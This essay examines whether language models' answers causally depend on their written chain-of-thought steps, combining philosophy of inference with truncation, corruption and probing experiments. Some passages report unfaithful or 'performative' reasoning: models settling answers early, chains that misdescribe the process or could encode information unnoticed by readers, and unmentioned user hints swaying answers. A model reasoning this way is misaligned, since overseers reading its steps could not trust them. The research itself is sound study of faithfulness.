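# Counterfactual dependence of answers on stated steps as a criterion for machine reasoning

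## The causal condition on inference and how it became a test for machines

A chain of thought is the series of steps that a large language model writes between a question and its final answer. Models do better on many problems when they write one, and developers now routinely train their most advanced models to do so. Whether this text is reasoning is a separate question. Many philosophers hold that a person infers a conclusion from some premises only if accepting the premises causes them to accept the conclusion. Experimenters have tested language models against a similar requirement by cutting, corrupting, rewording or regenerating the steps and checking whether the answer changes.

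*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes an example from a set of algebra word problems. Among an invented people, the Huhulians, 30% own at least one television, and 24% of those owners have four or more. The model must choose, from five options, the percentage of all Huhulians who have four or more. In its chain of thought, it restates the figures, identifies the percentage as 24% of 30%, multiplies 0.24 by 0.3 to get 7.2%, and names option D. The experimenters then ask for the single most likely answer, and the model gives D.

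A teacher who found those lines on a pupil's exam paper would say that the pupil had worked out the answer from the two figures. But the model might have answered D anyway, and the sentences before the answer might have had no effect on it.

### Why the order of the text settles nothing

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next token, P(token_i | token_1, …, token_{i−1}). The system picks a token, adds it to the end and feeds the longer sequence back in, as Millière and Buckner explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026). It produces both the chain of steps and the final answer, D, by this same procedure.

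A mechanism called attention lets the model draw on the preceding text at each position. When it reaches the final answer, it can therefore use the multiplication it has written as well as the original question, with both percentages and all five options. It might read 7.2% off its own working, compute the product afresh from the question as it answers, or recognise a familiar type of exam question and choose the option that usually fits. The transcript would look the same in each case. Lanham and colleagues note that the model produces the reasoning before the answer, but that this order "does not imply a causal one". They call reasoning post-hoc when the model writes its steps after the conclusion is already settled.

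In the example, the last sentence of the chain names option D. If the model just copies the letter from there, its answer depends on the chain, but perhaps not on the arithmetic. One therefore has to ask whether the answer depends on particular steps, rather than on the chain as a whole.

### Rain, wet streets and spilled coffee

Philosophers have drawn the same distinction between sequence and inference in human thought. In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) gives the example of someone who wakes up, recalls that it rained last night, knows that if it rained the streets are wet, and concludes that the streets are wet. The order of these thoughts is not enough to make them an inference, since many thoughts follow one another with no inferential link between them.

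The causal condition on inference is that the thinker's acceptance of his premises must "actually produce" his acceptance of the conclusion. This wording, the clearest of the requirement, comes from the philosopher Crispin Wright (2013), in *Comment on Paul Boghossian, "What is inference"*. Wright gives it while reporting an objection of Boghossian's and does not defend it. McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, explicitly assume that inference involves mental causation. The condition is more a shared assumption in this debate than a claim anyone has argued for at length, which matters when a test built on it gives an awkward result.

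Boghossian accepts that inference involves causation but thinks causation is far from sufficient. In a case he borrows from Alvin Plantinga, I see Aline and believe that I see her. This belief makes me drop my coffee, which stains my shirt, and I come to believe that my shirt is stained. The first belief helped to cause the second, but I did not infer the second from the first. Philosophers call such routes deviant causal chains. A more direct causal connection would not be enough either. Boghossian describes a habitual depressive in whom the thought "I am having so much fun" regularly and directly causes the thought that there is so much suffering in the world, yet he does not infer one from the other.

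### The dispute over taking

According to Boghossian, the depressive does not take the one thought to support the other. He therefore proposes a taking condition, on which a thinker who infers must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion for that reason. The condition reflects the idea that reasoning is something a person does to find out what follows from what, and does not merely happen to him. Boghossian also claims two smaller advantages for the condition. It explains why a mathematician minds being told that her inference is not deductively valid, while a scientist may not, because the two take their premises to support their conclusions in different ways. It also explains why no ordinary person can infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the Peano axioms, the basic axioms of arithmetic. The step would preserve truth, but without the proof we cannot see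 the axioms as supporting the theorem.

It is much harder to say what taking is. If it is a belief about support, it seems to require concepts that a child may not have, and children do reason. Boghossian's example is a boy playing hide-and-seek who sees his friend's bicycle against a tree and concludes that the friend must be behind the hedge. If the belief joins the premises, the thinker needs a further belief to connect the enlarged set of premises with the conclusion, and then another, without end. Treating taking as an intuition of support avoids some of these problems, but the intuition cannot explain without circularity why the inference is justified. If taking is following a rule, the thinker must apply the rule to the case, which seems to require another inference.

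Boghossian also considers what he calls the counterfactual proposal, on which certain premises are a thinker's reasons if the thinker would cite them when asked. He rejects it because what the thinker would say is evidence about their reasons and cannot make the premises their reasons. Despite its name, the proposal has little to do with the machine tests, because it concerns what a thinker would report, while the tests concern what the answer would have been if the steps had been different.

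Wright concludes that we should drop the taking condition. Suppose that taking requires a state in the thinker that registers the premises' support for the conclusion. If the state has a general content, such as that all moves of this type are in order, the thinker must make a new inference to work out that the present move is of this type. If the content is specific to the present move, the thinker needs a way of arriving at such a state for endlessly many new cases, and the only plausible way is to infer it from something general. Any workable account must therefore allow some proper transitions that no such state controls, and Wright asks why inference should not be one of them.

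Wright offers a Simple Proposal in place of the condition. On this proposal, a thinker infers q from certain premises when he accepts each of them, moves to accept q, and does so for the reason that he accepts them. Wright requires that those acceptances fully explain the move, so if the thinker's reasons included a further premise, he did not infer q from exactly the premises listed. Wright says that he does not claim to know what it is to do something for a reason.

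McHugh and Way raise the regress objection and the worry about over-intellectualising, and they distinguish taking premises as support from treating them as support. Someone who takes premises as support represents them as supporting the conclusion, while someone who treats them as support only handles them in a way that would be appropriate if they did support it. McHugh and Way find it plausible that inference involves treating, but they see no good argument that it always involves taking.

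Hlobil makes a different kind of objection in *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*. It would be absurd to assert "Q; therefore P; but the inference from Q to P is a bad one". Hlobil thinks that a theory of inference has to explain this absurdity, and that the taking condition appeals to us mainly because we have partly noticed it. He considers the condition the wrong place to begin, though he does not call it false. His argument does not affect the causal condition, because he sets aside the clause about drawing the conclusion *because* of the taking.

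Smithies's position in *Inference Without the Taking Condition* is the closest to something an experimenter could use. He holds that inference needs only the right kind of causal dependence between a person's representations of the premises and of the conclusion. On his view, a toddler who hears the front door and calls out "Dada!" has inferred who is there, even without a concept of premises supporting a conclusion. In the case of the depressive, the thought about fun most likely activates a gloomy belief he already held, so it triggers the belief without being its basis.

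Smithies then reverses the example. Suppose the depressive does take his having fun to support the claim that the world is full of suffering, and this combination, by mere association, makes him believe that he is the King of Spain. Nobody would call that an inference. It is no more an inference if the same association happens to produce the belief about suffering, even though taking is now present and has helped to cause the conclusion. This seems right, and it seriously weakens the idea that taking distinguishes inference from association. But the distinction now depends entirely on the words "the right kind". Smithies offers no analysis of them and doubts that anyone can give one.

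### Counterfactual dependence and intervention

The experimenters became interested in causation for a different reason. Lanham and colleagues wanted to know whether people can rely on a model's stated steps as an explanation of its answer, for instance in medicine. A transcript doesn't show whether one thought produced another inside the model, so they needed a sign of causation that they could observe in the model's behaviour.

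That something is counterfactual dependence. An answer depends on a step if a different answer would have come, or would have been more likely, had the step been absent or different. In the television problem, D depends on the multiplication if the model would have been less inclined to give D without it. The dependence can be a matter of degree. Lanham and colleagues record the probability that the model gives to each option, so a fall in the probability of D from, say, 95% to 60% would count, even though D would still be the likeliest answer. (Those two figures are invented for illustration.)

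Finding out what the answer would have been if a step had been different requires an intervention, which is a change made from outside to one part of a process to see what follows from that change alone. Collecting transcripts can't show whether the answer depends on the chain. Chains that arrive at 7.2% will nearly always go with the answer D, but they would do so equally if the question caused both and the chain contributed nothing. Millière and Buckner draw the same contrast for the inside of a model. Decoding information from a model's internal values shows that the information is there, but not whether the model uses it. When researchers erased information about singular and plural from those values, the model became worse at matching verbs to their subjects, which is good evidence that it was using that information.

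The simplest causal picture of a chain of thought has three parts and three arrows:

```
question ------> steps ------> answer
    |                            ^
    |                            |
    +----------------------------+
```

Observation alone misleads because of the arrow from question to steps. For the answer to count as inferred from the steps, the causal condition requires the arrow from steps to answer. The long arrow underneath represents everything the model can do with the question directly. To test for the arrow from steps to answer, an experimenter holds the question Q fixed, replaces the steps S with altered steps S′, and compares P(answer | Q, S) with P(answer | Q, S′).

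This design suits language models better than people. A person whose notes have been secretly altered may still remember what she wrote. A typical language model computes its answer from the text in front of it and keeps no separate memory of an earlier draft, so replacing the text replaces everything the steps could have contributed. But the altered text may be something the model would never have written, in which case the model may be reacting to its oddity. And if the steps and the question are each enough to yield D, removing the steps won't change the answer, even though the model may have used them.

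A strong long arrow, running directly from question to answer, is evidence against the claim that the model inferred the answer from its *written* steps, but it leaves open whether the model reasoned at all. The television question contains both premises, so a model that goes straight from the question to 7.2% may well have multiplied the two figures internally. On some accounts, that would be an inference from exactly the right premises. Wright's demand for a complete explanation also applies here, because when the question and the written steps both directly affect the answer, the model did not draw it from the written steps alone.

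### Necessary, sufficient, or a piece of evidence

People who use dependence as a criterion for machine reasoning can mean quite different things by it.

They may mean that dependence is necessary, so a model has not inferred its answer from steps that made no difference to it. This claim is the closest to the causal condition, but it is stronger. The causal condition requires only that the premises produce the conclusion, and a cause can produce an effect that would have happened anyway. Anyone who holds that dependence is necessary needs to explain such cases.

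Those who use this criterion may mean that dependence is sufficient for inference. Without qualification, that claim is hard to defend. The belief about the stained shirt depends on the sight of Aline, and a model that copies the letter D from the last line of its chain gives an answer that depends on that line, but neither the person nor the model has made the inference that the criterion would attribute to them. Smithies does not support the unqualified claim either. He thinks dependence of the right kind is sufficient, and a changed answer does not show which kind of dependence is present.

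Or they may mean only that dependence is evidence. Lanham and colleagues treat their own tests this way, although they are testing for faithfulness rather than inference. They take no single test as conclusive, and use each to rule out one way the stated reasoning could be unfaithful. This is the most modest of the claims and the easiest to believe, but anyone who makes it still has to say how strong the evidence is and which rival explanation it counts against.

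Lanham and colleagues, using a definition from Jacovi and Goldberg, call stated reasoning faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Faithfulness is thus a relation between a description and a process, while dependence is a relation between a cause and an effect, and either can occur without the other. Suppose the model multiplies 0.24 by 0.3 internally as it reads the question, and then writes a chain that reports this multiplication correctly. The chain is faithful, but the answer does not depend on it. Now suppose the choice of words in a chain carries information that helps the model to answer, in a code no human reader would notice. The answer depends on the chain, but the chain misdescribes how the model reached it. Lanham and colleagues accept both possibilities. They add that reasoning that is not post-hoc has fewer ways of being unfaithful,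 so finding dependence makes faithfulness somewhat more likely.

Human beings show the same split. As Smithies remarks, people sometimes act for one reason while believing that they act for another.

### From beliefs to written sentences

The philosophers above were all writing about thinkers. Boghossian restricts inference to conscious, voluntary reasoning with beliefs, carried out by a whole person. A sentence in a chain of thought is a string of tokens. Applying the causal condition to a model therefore assumes that when a step is in the model's text, something in the model plays the role that accepting the step's content plays in a person, and that the process leading from there to the answer plays the role of drawing a conclusion. Changing the text amounts to changing the premises only if that assumption holds.

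How demanding this condition is depends on the theory of inference. Wright makes it a little easier to meet by widening inference from belief to acceptance in general, which includes supposing something for the sake of argument, so a model need not believe its steps in any full sense. Language models are unlikely to count as reasoning on accounts as demanding as Boghossian's. Millière and Buckner point out that it is controversial whether language models have beliefs at all, and that if they have none, such accounts directly imply that they cannot reason. *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) also considers the demanding account in relation to language models, and observes that "taking" sounds psychologically sophisticated, although Boghossian denies that it requires thoughts about one's own thoughts.

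That work compares Boghossian's account with a less demanding one from Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's *Inferential Transitions*. They hold that inference is at its core a transition between representations with a sentence-like structure, guided by a logical rule built into the system. The thinker need not be conscious of it. They cite an experiment in which people read "if p then q" and then saw p for 50 milliseconds, too briefly to notice. This made q easier to process. Flashing q did not make p easier to process, as one would expect if people apply *modus ponens* without knowing it and do not merely associate p with q. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also distinguish inference from association by how each can be changed. Someone who learns that bananas are really red will stop inferring that something is yellow because it is a banana, while an association changes only through retraining. A system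 could meet this standard without humanlike beliefs, but the standard applies to its internal states, and the text it writes is at best evidence of those states.

The carrying assumption can also fail in an ordinary way. When a person works through a proof on a scratchpad, what she writes at one step is a key part of what she uses to work out the next. Millière and Buckner warn that this may not be true of a model, and report evidence that the content and validity of its steps can be surprisingly unrelated to whether its answer is right. The steps are always among the model's inputs, but how the model uses them is an open question.

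Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, argues that the word "reasoning" does not fit what language models do. He describes a language model as a Markov kernel, a function that assigns to each stretch of text a probability distribution over the next token. If a model really followed logic, he suggests, it should give nearly the same distribution for logically equivalent texts, and a very high probability to whatever follows by a valid rule. Training enforces neither property. It rewards matching the statistics of a body of text, so any consistency that resembles reasoning is a regularity learned from the data. Højer prefers the word "inference", in the statistical sense of generalising from sample data, which differs from Boghossian's sense.

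This argument is right that the form of an output is poor evidence of the process behind it, but the rest is less convincing. Inconsistency shows at most that a model reasons badly, and even Boghossian's very strict standard for reasoning readily allows for bad reasoning. The inference from what a model was trained on to what it can do is also weak. Millière and Buckner call it the redescription fallacy, and they describe a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) that learned, from training on next-token prediction in simple programs, to trace chains of variable assignments whatever the variables and values were. Højer's formal description does not rule out the tests either. A Markov kernel gives one distribution over answers for a question with its original steps and another for the same question with altered steps. An experimenter can measure the difference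 between them without first settling what to call the process.

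## Truncation: what the model answers when the steps are cut short

The simplest intervention on a chain of thought is truncation, which some researchers call early answering or forced answering. Experimenters keep the question and the first few steps, delete the rest, and ask the model to answer immediately. If it gives the same answer as it did after the whole chain, it did not need the deleted steps to reach that answer.

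### Cutting the chain after every sentence

Lanham and colleagues ran the test in 2023 on a 175-billion-parameter model that Anthropic had tuned with human feedback to act as a helpful assistant. (Parameters are the numbers in a network that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of its size.) They picked eight multiple-choice tasks on which they expected explicit reasoning to help. The model wrote 100 chains for each question, with some randomness in its word choice so that the chains differed. The chains averaged four sentences, which is short by present standards.

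The experimenters cut each chain before its first sentence and after every sentence, and asked the model for its answer at each cut. The chain for the television problem has four sentences. The third does the multiplication and the fourth names option D. If the model answers D with no chain, it doesn't need the sentences to reach that answer. If it switches to D only after the third sentence, the multiplication probably caused the change. If it switches only after the fourth, it may just be copying the letter.

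Lanham and colleagues recorded how often the model's answer after seeing part of the chain matched its own final answer, whether or not that final answer was correct. The curve of agreement against the share of the chain seen reaches 100% at the full chain. The area between this curve and the 100% line, called the area over the curve, measures how much the answer depends on the later text. In an invented case with four equally spaced cut points, agreement is 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0. The shortfalls are 0.6, 0.5, 0.1 and 0, and their average, 0.30, is the area over the curve. The score doesn't show where in the chain the answer changed, since agreement of 0.4, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.0 also gives 0.30.

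| Task | Content | Area over the curve | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | Algebra word problems | 0.44 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA | Logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam | 0.26 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU | Exam questions from 57 subjects | 0.12 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how a text continues | 0.12 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite misconceptions | 0.11 | 59% | 63% |
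| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 0.07 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge | School science, harder questions | 0.05 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy | School science, easier questions | 0.02 | 96% | 96% |

On the algebra problems, the chain changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time, and agreement between the truncated-chain and full-chain answers stayed low until the last two sentences. On the three science tasks at the bottom of the table, the chain changed the answer less than 10% of the time.

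How much a model's answers depend on its chain is only weakly related to how much the chain improves accuracy. On LogiQA the chain raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the answers depended on it more than they did on any other task except algebra. On HellaSwag the chain lowered accuracy. The area over the curve counts answers that the chain changes from right to wrong as well as those it changes from wrong to right.

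The bottom row of the table also reflects a limit of the test, which can detect little dependence when questions are easy. If a model is right 96% of the time both with and without a chain, the two answers must both be right, and therefore the same, on at least 92% of questions.

### Model size, accuracy and a bias towards one letter

Lanham and colleagues suspected that a more capable model would depend less on its chain, because it could more often answer without one. To test this on models of different sizes from one family, they compared only the answers given with no chain and with the full chain, which took less compute than the full truncation test. The tasks ranked in much the same order as they had in that test.

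On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. On six, it changed its answer more often than any other model, including the smaller ones. The researchers also gave the models sums with between 2 and 16 numbers to add. Larger models depended less on their written working at every level of difficulty, and each model depended less on it for easier sums. The researchers concluded that models produce faithful chains on a task only when they are capable enough but not too capable.

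Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison on three families of openly available models and found a partly similar pattern. In the Llama 2 family, the larger models changed their answers less. In the Pythia family, dependence rose with size and then fell, but it peaked at about 1 billion parameters, far below 13 billion. On the addition problems, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model depended most on its chain for both two-digit and three-digit sums. Difficulty therefore did not shift the peak, though with only three model sizes they could have missed a shift.

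Bentham and colleagues also noticed that some small models favour a particular letter. They illustrate this in their slides with the television problem. If a model answers D when 7.2% is option D, and still answers D after reordering makes 7.2% option E, it is choosing the letter. Such a model gives the same answer with and without a chain, so it appears to have worked out its answer in advance, although it has worked out nothing.

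To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues divided the rate of unchanged answers by the rate at which the model, without a chain, picks the same letter after a random reshuffle of the options:

```
normalised score = (same answer with and without chain)
                   / (same letter after reshuffling, without chain)
```

A high score is supposed to mean that the chain is unfaithful. After the correction, the weak models' scores fell, and scores correlated strongly with accuracy. A linear fit explained 74% of the variation, up from 2.5%. Bentham and colleagues took this as a reason not to use the score to measure faithfulness, because it would imply that more accurate models automatically have less faithful chains.

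Their objection has merit, but part of the correlation comes from the correction itself, because dividing by the reshuffling rate raises the scores of accurate models. A model that always answers D gives the same letter with or without a chain, and also after the options are reshuffled, so it scores 1 divided by 1, or 1. A model that gets every four-option question right with or without a chain also gives the same answer in both cases. But a random reshuffle leaves the right answer under the same letter only about a quarter of the time, so this model scores about 4.

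Even without a correction, the ARC Easy figures show the simpler problem, which is that high accuracy forces a model's answers to agree whether or not its chain is cut short. This is a bigger problem for measuring faithfulness than for measuring dependence. A model that answers correctly without its chain didn't need the chain for that answer, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the chain misdescribes how the model got there. Bentham and colleagues suggest that capable models may hold the information in the steps in their parameters and use it even when they don't write it out.

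### Reading the answer before the text reveals it

The models in those studies wrote a few sentences when asked to think step by step. Developers have since trained models to write long chains before they reply, using reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two of these models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They used GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and a corrected version of MMLU. At each point in a chain, they tried to predict the model's eventual answer in three ways.

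The first was truncation. They cut the chain of reasoning short, marked the thinking as finished, started the answer for the model, and read off the probabilities of the four answer letters.

The second was a probe, a small classifier trained to predict R1's final answer from the model's internal values. It combined values from all the text up to the cut and learned which positions to weight most. On MMLU its accuracy was 88%, averaged over positions in the chain, compared with 32% for a simpler probe that used one position at a time.

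The third was another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the chain so far. It was told to infer which option the text was leaning towards, without solving the question, and to abstain if the text gave no sign.

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the chain, while the reader reached similar accuracy only later. Boppana and colleagues call such chains performative, because the model had apparently settled on an answer but kept writing as if it had not. Asked what the term "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, although the probe's confidence in its answer was over 90% from the first step. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started with much lower accuracy and improved gradually.

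To measure the difference, they fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy over the course of the chain and compared the slopes. A difference near zero means the probe and the reader improve at the same pace, as they would if the model were working out its answer in the text. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. With forced answers in place of the probe, it was 0.505 and 0.010. The contrast between the two benchmarks was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227 with the probe.

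These figures measure pace, so a probe that stayed ahead of the reader by a constant margin would score zero, even though the text lagged behind throughout. A reader that abstains until the text favors an answer will also start low and climb, which explains some of the gap on MMLU.

To check that the probe was not solving the questions itself, Boppana and colleagues trained one on random labels, and it performed at about chance. This check rules out little, because random labels contain no pattern that would carry over to new questions, however much computing the probe can do. The forced answers are better support because the model itself produces them. Even a perfect probe, like any decoding of internal values, would not show whether the model uses the information.

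A model may settle on its answer early and also announce it early in the text, so settling early does not alone make a chain performative. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared how often a model had committed to its answer by the midpoint of its chain with how closely the timing of that commitment matched the text. Across 56 combinations of model and task, the two measures were almost uncorrelated (0.048).

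### Backtracking and stopping early

Long chains often contain phrases such as "Wait" or "Let me reconsider", where the model seems to revise its reasoning. If these phrases were equally common when the answer was already settled, that would suggest they were only a habit. Boppana and colleagues used Gemini to mark backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations in R1's chains on MMLU. They then separated out the 215 of 522 chains in which the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout.

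Such moments occurred at a rate of 0.020 per step in the confident chains, compared with 0.045 in chains with large shifts of belief. Backtracking itself was rare in both, at 0.001 and 0.003. GPT-OSS showed the same pattern. This is decent evidence that visible hesitation goes with real uncertainty. But the paper's summary goes too far in saying that these moments occur "almost exclusively" in chains with large shifts of belief, since the confident chains had nearly half as many per step.

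The researchers also could not show that the hesitation and the change of answer happen together. They looked for shifts of at least 20% in the probe's confidence within ten steps of a marked moment, and the results varied with the model, the task and the size of the window. But in one striking case, the question was about Python 3 and the probe put about 90% confidence in an answer that would have been right for Python 2. At step 38, the difference between the versions came up in the chain, and the text and the probe's prediction both changed. If the experimenters had stopped the model just before that step, they would have had a confident wrong answer.

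If later steps often make no difference, a developer can save compute by leaving them out. Boppana and colleagues report that stopping when the probe is confident enough saves up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond at similar accuracy. Their detailed results for R1 differ somewhat, with savings of 68% and 50% when the model keeps 97% of its original accuracy.

Several other studies shorten reasoning to save tokens. They tend to measure accuracy, whereas Lanham and colleagues measured agreement with the answer given after the full chain. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that removing 67.4% of the reasoning tokens lowered accuracy by 8.6%. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025), keeping only the first three-quarters of each chain barely lowered accuracy. Shorter chains also corrected some answers that had been wrong after the full chain. In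 those cases the later steps had made the answer wrong, but average accuracy can hide this effect if truncation also turns other answers from right to wrong.

The area over the curve has changed meaning in the same way. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) calculates it from accuracy at intervals of 20% of the chain. Scores calculated this way are not comparable with those from 2023, because a model that gets a question wrong at every cut now counts as depending heavily on its chain, even if it gives the same wrong answer each time.

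### How often the answer moves

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, stay closer to the original design. They made four Qwen3 models and GPT-OSS-20B give an answer after every sentence of reasoning, and recorded the last point at which the answer changed. For the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, they report that the answer changed on only 32% of questions, and that the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change.

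That average covers very different tasks. Qwen3-4B's answer stayed the same throughout in about 98% of cases when it had to choose which software tool to use, but in only 19% of mathematical problems with numerical answers. Even on harder tests, including Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level academic questions) and problems from a 2026 mathematics competition, between 32% and 67% of the tokens came after the last change of answer.

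On the multiple-choice and numerical tasks, models also switched briefly to another answer about three times per chain, returning to the original within three sentences. Datta and colleagues treat these switches as noise and filter them out by requiring a new answer to hold for several sentences. This lowers the number of changes on numerical problems from about eight per chain to about two. The filter is reasonable for deciding when to stop a model, but it assumes that a brief switch was never a real change in the model's answer.

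The kind of training matters too. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, compared answers before and after the chain on tasks such as common-sense questions, where earlier work had mostly found that a chain helps little. Ordinary instruction-tuned models changed their answer 25% of the time, and models trained to reason by reinforcement learning 24%. Distilled models, which learn by imitating the chains of a stronger reasoning model, changed theirs 65% of the time, partly because they started out much less certain.

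Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tracked the probability of the final answer through the chain. In the distilled models, it often jumped near the end, frequently at the last step. *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (2025) found that one of these models, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen, often settled on its answer early. Both findings could be true, because an option can become the most probable answer early and still gain most of its probability late.

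Comparing only the model's top answers misses changes in how much probability it gives them. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a study of models that forecast events, reports that the model's immediate answer matched its most common answer after free reasoning on 67% of test questions. Reasoning concentrated probability further on the leading candidate for about two-thirds of questions, but improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. Many of these forecasts therefore depended on the reasoning to some degree, even where the top answer stayed the same.

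### What an early answer leaves open

Suppose a model answers D when its chain of ten steps is cut after the third, and also at every later cut. The last seven steps were unnecessary for D, given the first three. This doesn't show whether the first three produced D. The experimenter can cut further back, and if the model answers D with no steps at all, it could have reached D without the chain, though it may still have used the chain when it had one.

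Lewis-Lim and colleagues point out that a model might consider the alternatives in its chain, reject them and return to its first choice. In that case they would expect its confidence to shift along the way, and in one reasoning model, QwQ-32B, confidence did shift during chains that left the answer unchanged. They also inserted hints into questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. In some distilled models, confidence in the hinted answer rose over the course of a chain that never mentioned using the hint. In the reasoning models, confidence was high from the start even when the chain acknowledged the hint. Whether confidence rises or stays flat therefore does not show whether a chain is an honest account of how the model reached its answer.

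Demanding an immediate answer raises a further doubt, because the experimenter chooses where the chain ends. Researchers call such an abrupt ending off-policy, meaning that the model would have been unlikely to write it at that point. *OS-Pruner* (2026), a study of when to stop a chain, found that some models, when cut off very early and left free to write their answer, continued reasoning in the answer. On a polynomial multiplication problem, one distilled model used its chain only to recall the method and did the working afterwards. Experimenters can prevent this by allowing the model only a single letter, but then they may be asking for a guess that the model would never have made on its own.

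The three-way comparison by Boppana and colleagues gives some idea of how much forcing an answer affects the results. The probe doesn't require the model to answer, and for the full-sized R1 its results were similar to those from forced answers. For the smaller distilled models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, forced answers became worse predictors of the final answer in the second half of the chain, while the probe did not. Boppana and colleagues suggest that a model interrupted at that stage may rely too heavily on whatever it is working on and give an answer that is merely plausible.

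A model may reach the same answer in a different way when its steps are cut short. On the television problem, a model that has to answer at once might guess D from the type of question, though it would have done the multiplication if allowed to continue. The truncation test would still count the two answers as matching.

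## Corruption: what happens when an error is put into a step

A corruption test leaves a step in the chain but makes it false. If a pupil misreads 24% as 20% and then multiplies correctly, her teacher can tell from the wrong product that she used the misread figure. Likewise, if a model derives its answer from a step, an error in that step should show up in the answer.

Experimenters put an error into a step in three main ways. Some insert a mistake and let the model write the rest of the chain, so the error can spread to later steps, but the model can also correct it. Others alter the numbers in a step and demand the answer immediately, which prevents a written correction but also prevents the step from affecting later ones. Still others edit an intermediate result from which the answer follows by a fixed rule, such as the ticks on a marking sheet. Because they know which new answer the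 edit implies, they can tell whether the model follows the edit or is merely disrupted by it.

The errors themselves vary too. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) covers five kinds of corruption: arithmetic mistakes, wrong unit conversions, sycophancy, skipped steps and superfluous steps.

### Letting the model continue from a mistake

Lanham and colleagues ran the first kind of test on the same eight tasks and the same model as their truncation test. A language model without the assistant tuning rewrote one sentence of a chain to contain a mistake. The experimenters deleted everything after that sentence, let the original model continue from there, and asked for the final answer. They judged that at least 80% of the rewritten sentences contained a plausible mistake.

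In the television problem, the rewritten sentence gives the share of television owners with four or more sets as 20%, when the question says 24%. The model then takes 20% of 30% and gets 6%. None of the five options is 6%, and the model picks C, which is 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues cite this case as an example of a model choosing the option closest to its result, which they say often happens when no option matches. But D, which is 7.2%, is slightly closer to 6%. If the model had chosen the closest option, it would have answered D, as it did before, and the test would have recorded no change even though the error had changed the calculated result.

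They scored the results as they had for truncation, by the area over the curve of unchanged answers. AQuA's algebra problems scored highest, at 0.52, followed by LogiQA at 0.31. HellaSwag, MMLU and TruthfulQA scored between 0.20 and 0.23, OpenBookQA 0.15, ARC Challenge 0.11 and ARC Easy 0.07. The order is almost the same as under truncation, which suggests that the two tests measure the same thing.

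Every one of these scores is higher than the truncation score for the same task. One likely reason is that a false step can mislead a model that would have answered correctly with no step at all. The answer then depends on the step, but that doesn't show that the model needed it. Another reason is that the model wrote its continuations with some randomness, so a few answers would have changed even after an unaltered sentence, and the score includes those.

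### Answers built from subquestions

The form of the chain greatly affects how far an error spreads. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of getting a model to reason, using 1,200 questions from four tasks and a model with the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3. The first was ordinary chain of thought. In the second, chain-of-thought decomposition, the model listed simpler subquestions and answered them as it went. In the third, factored decomposition, it answered each subquestion in a separate context, without seeing the original question, and then received the collected answers.

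One of their questions is whether The Shins formed before Paramore. The subquestions are when each band formed, the answers are 1996 and 2004, and the final answer comes from comparing the two years. The experimenters corrupted three randomly chosen steps in each piece of reasoning, one at a time, and let the model write the rest.

The corruption changed 9.6% of answers for ordinary chains, 28.7% for chain-of-thought decomposition and 33.6% for factored decomposition. Accuracy without corruption was 86.0%, 85.6% and 81.8% respectively, so chain-of-thought decomposition roughly tripled the effect of an error while lowering accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. Radhakrishnan and colleagues suggest that the format helps because it makes clear how the answers to subquestions relate to the final answer.

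Their truncation results complicate this. On a scale where higher means that the answer depended on more of the reasoning, ordinary chains scored 10.8, chain-of-thought decomposition 11.7, and factored decomposition 20.5. So chain-of-thought decomposition made the answer much more sensitive to false steps without making the steps much more necessary. These results are compatible, since a model that can recall when both bands formed doesn't need a list to answer, but may still use the wrong date if the list gives 1990 for Paramore.

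The extra sensitivity also did not protect the model from influences it did not mention. When the user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 21.3 percentage points with ordinary chains and 29.1 with chain-of-thought decomposition, but only 9.2 with factored decomposition. The experimenters never found a mention of the suggestion in the reasoning. A user's hint can shape the subquestions and their answers, and the final answer can then depend strictly on those.

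### Ignored or repaired

All these scores treat an unchanged answer as a sign that the model did not use the step. But the answer can also stay the same because the model corrected the error, as a good reasoner would. Someone who finds a miscopied figure in her working, corrects it from the question and reaches the right answer would get the same score on a corruption test as someone who never looked at the working.

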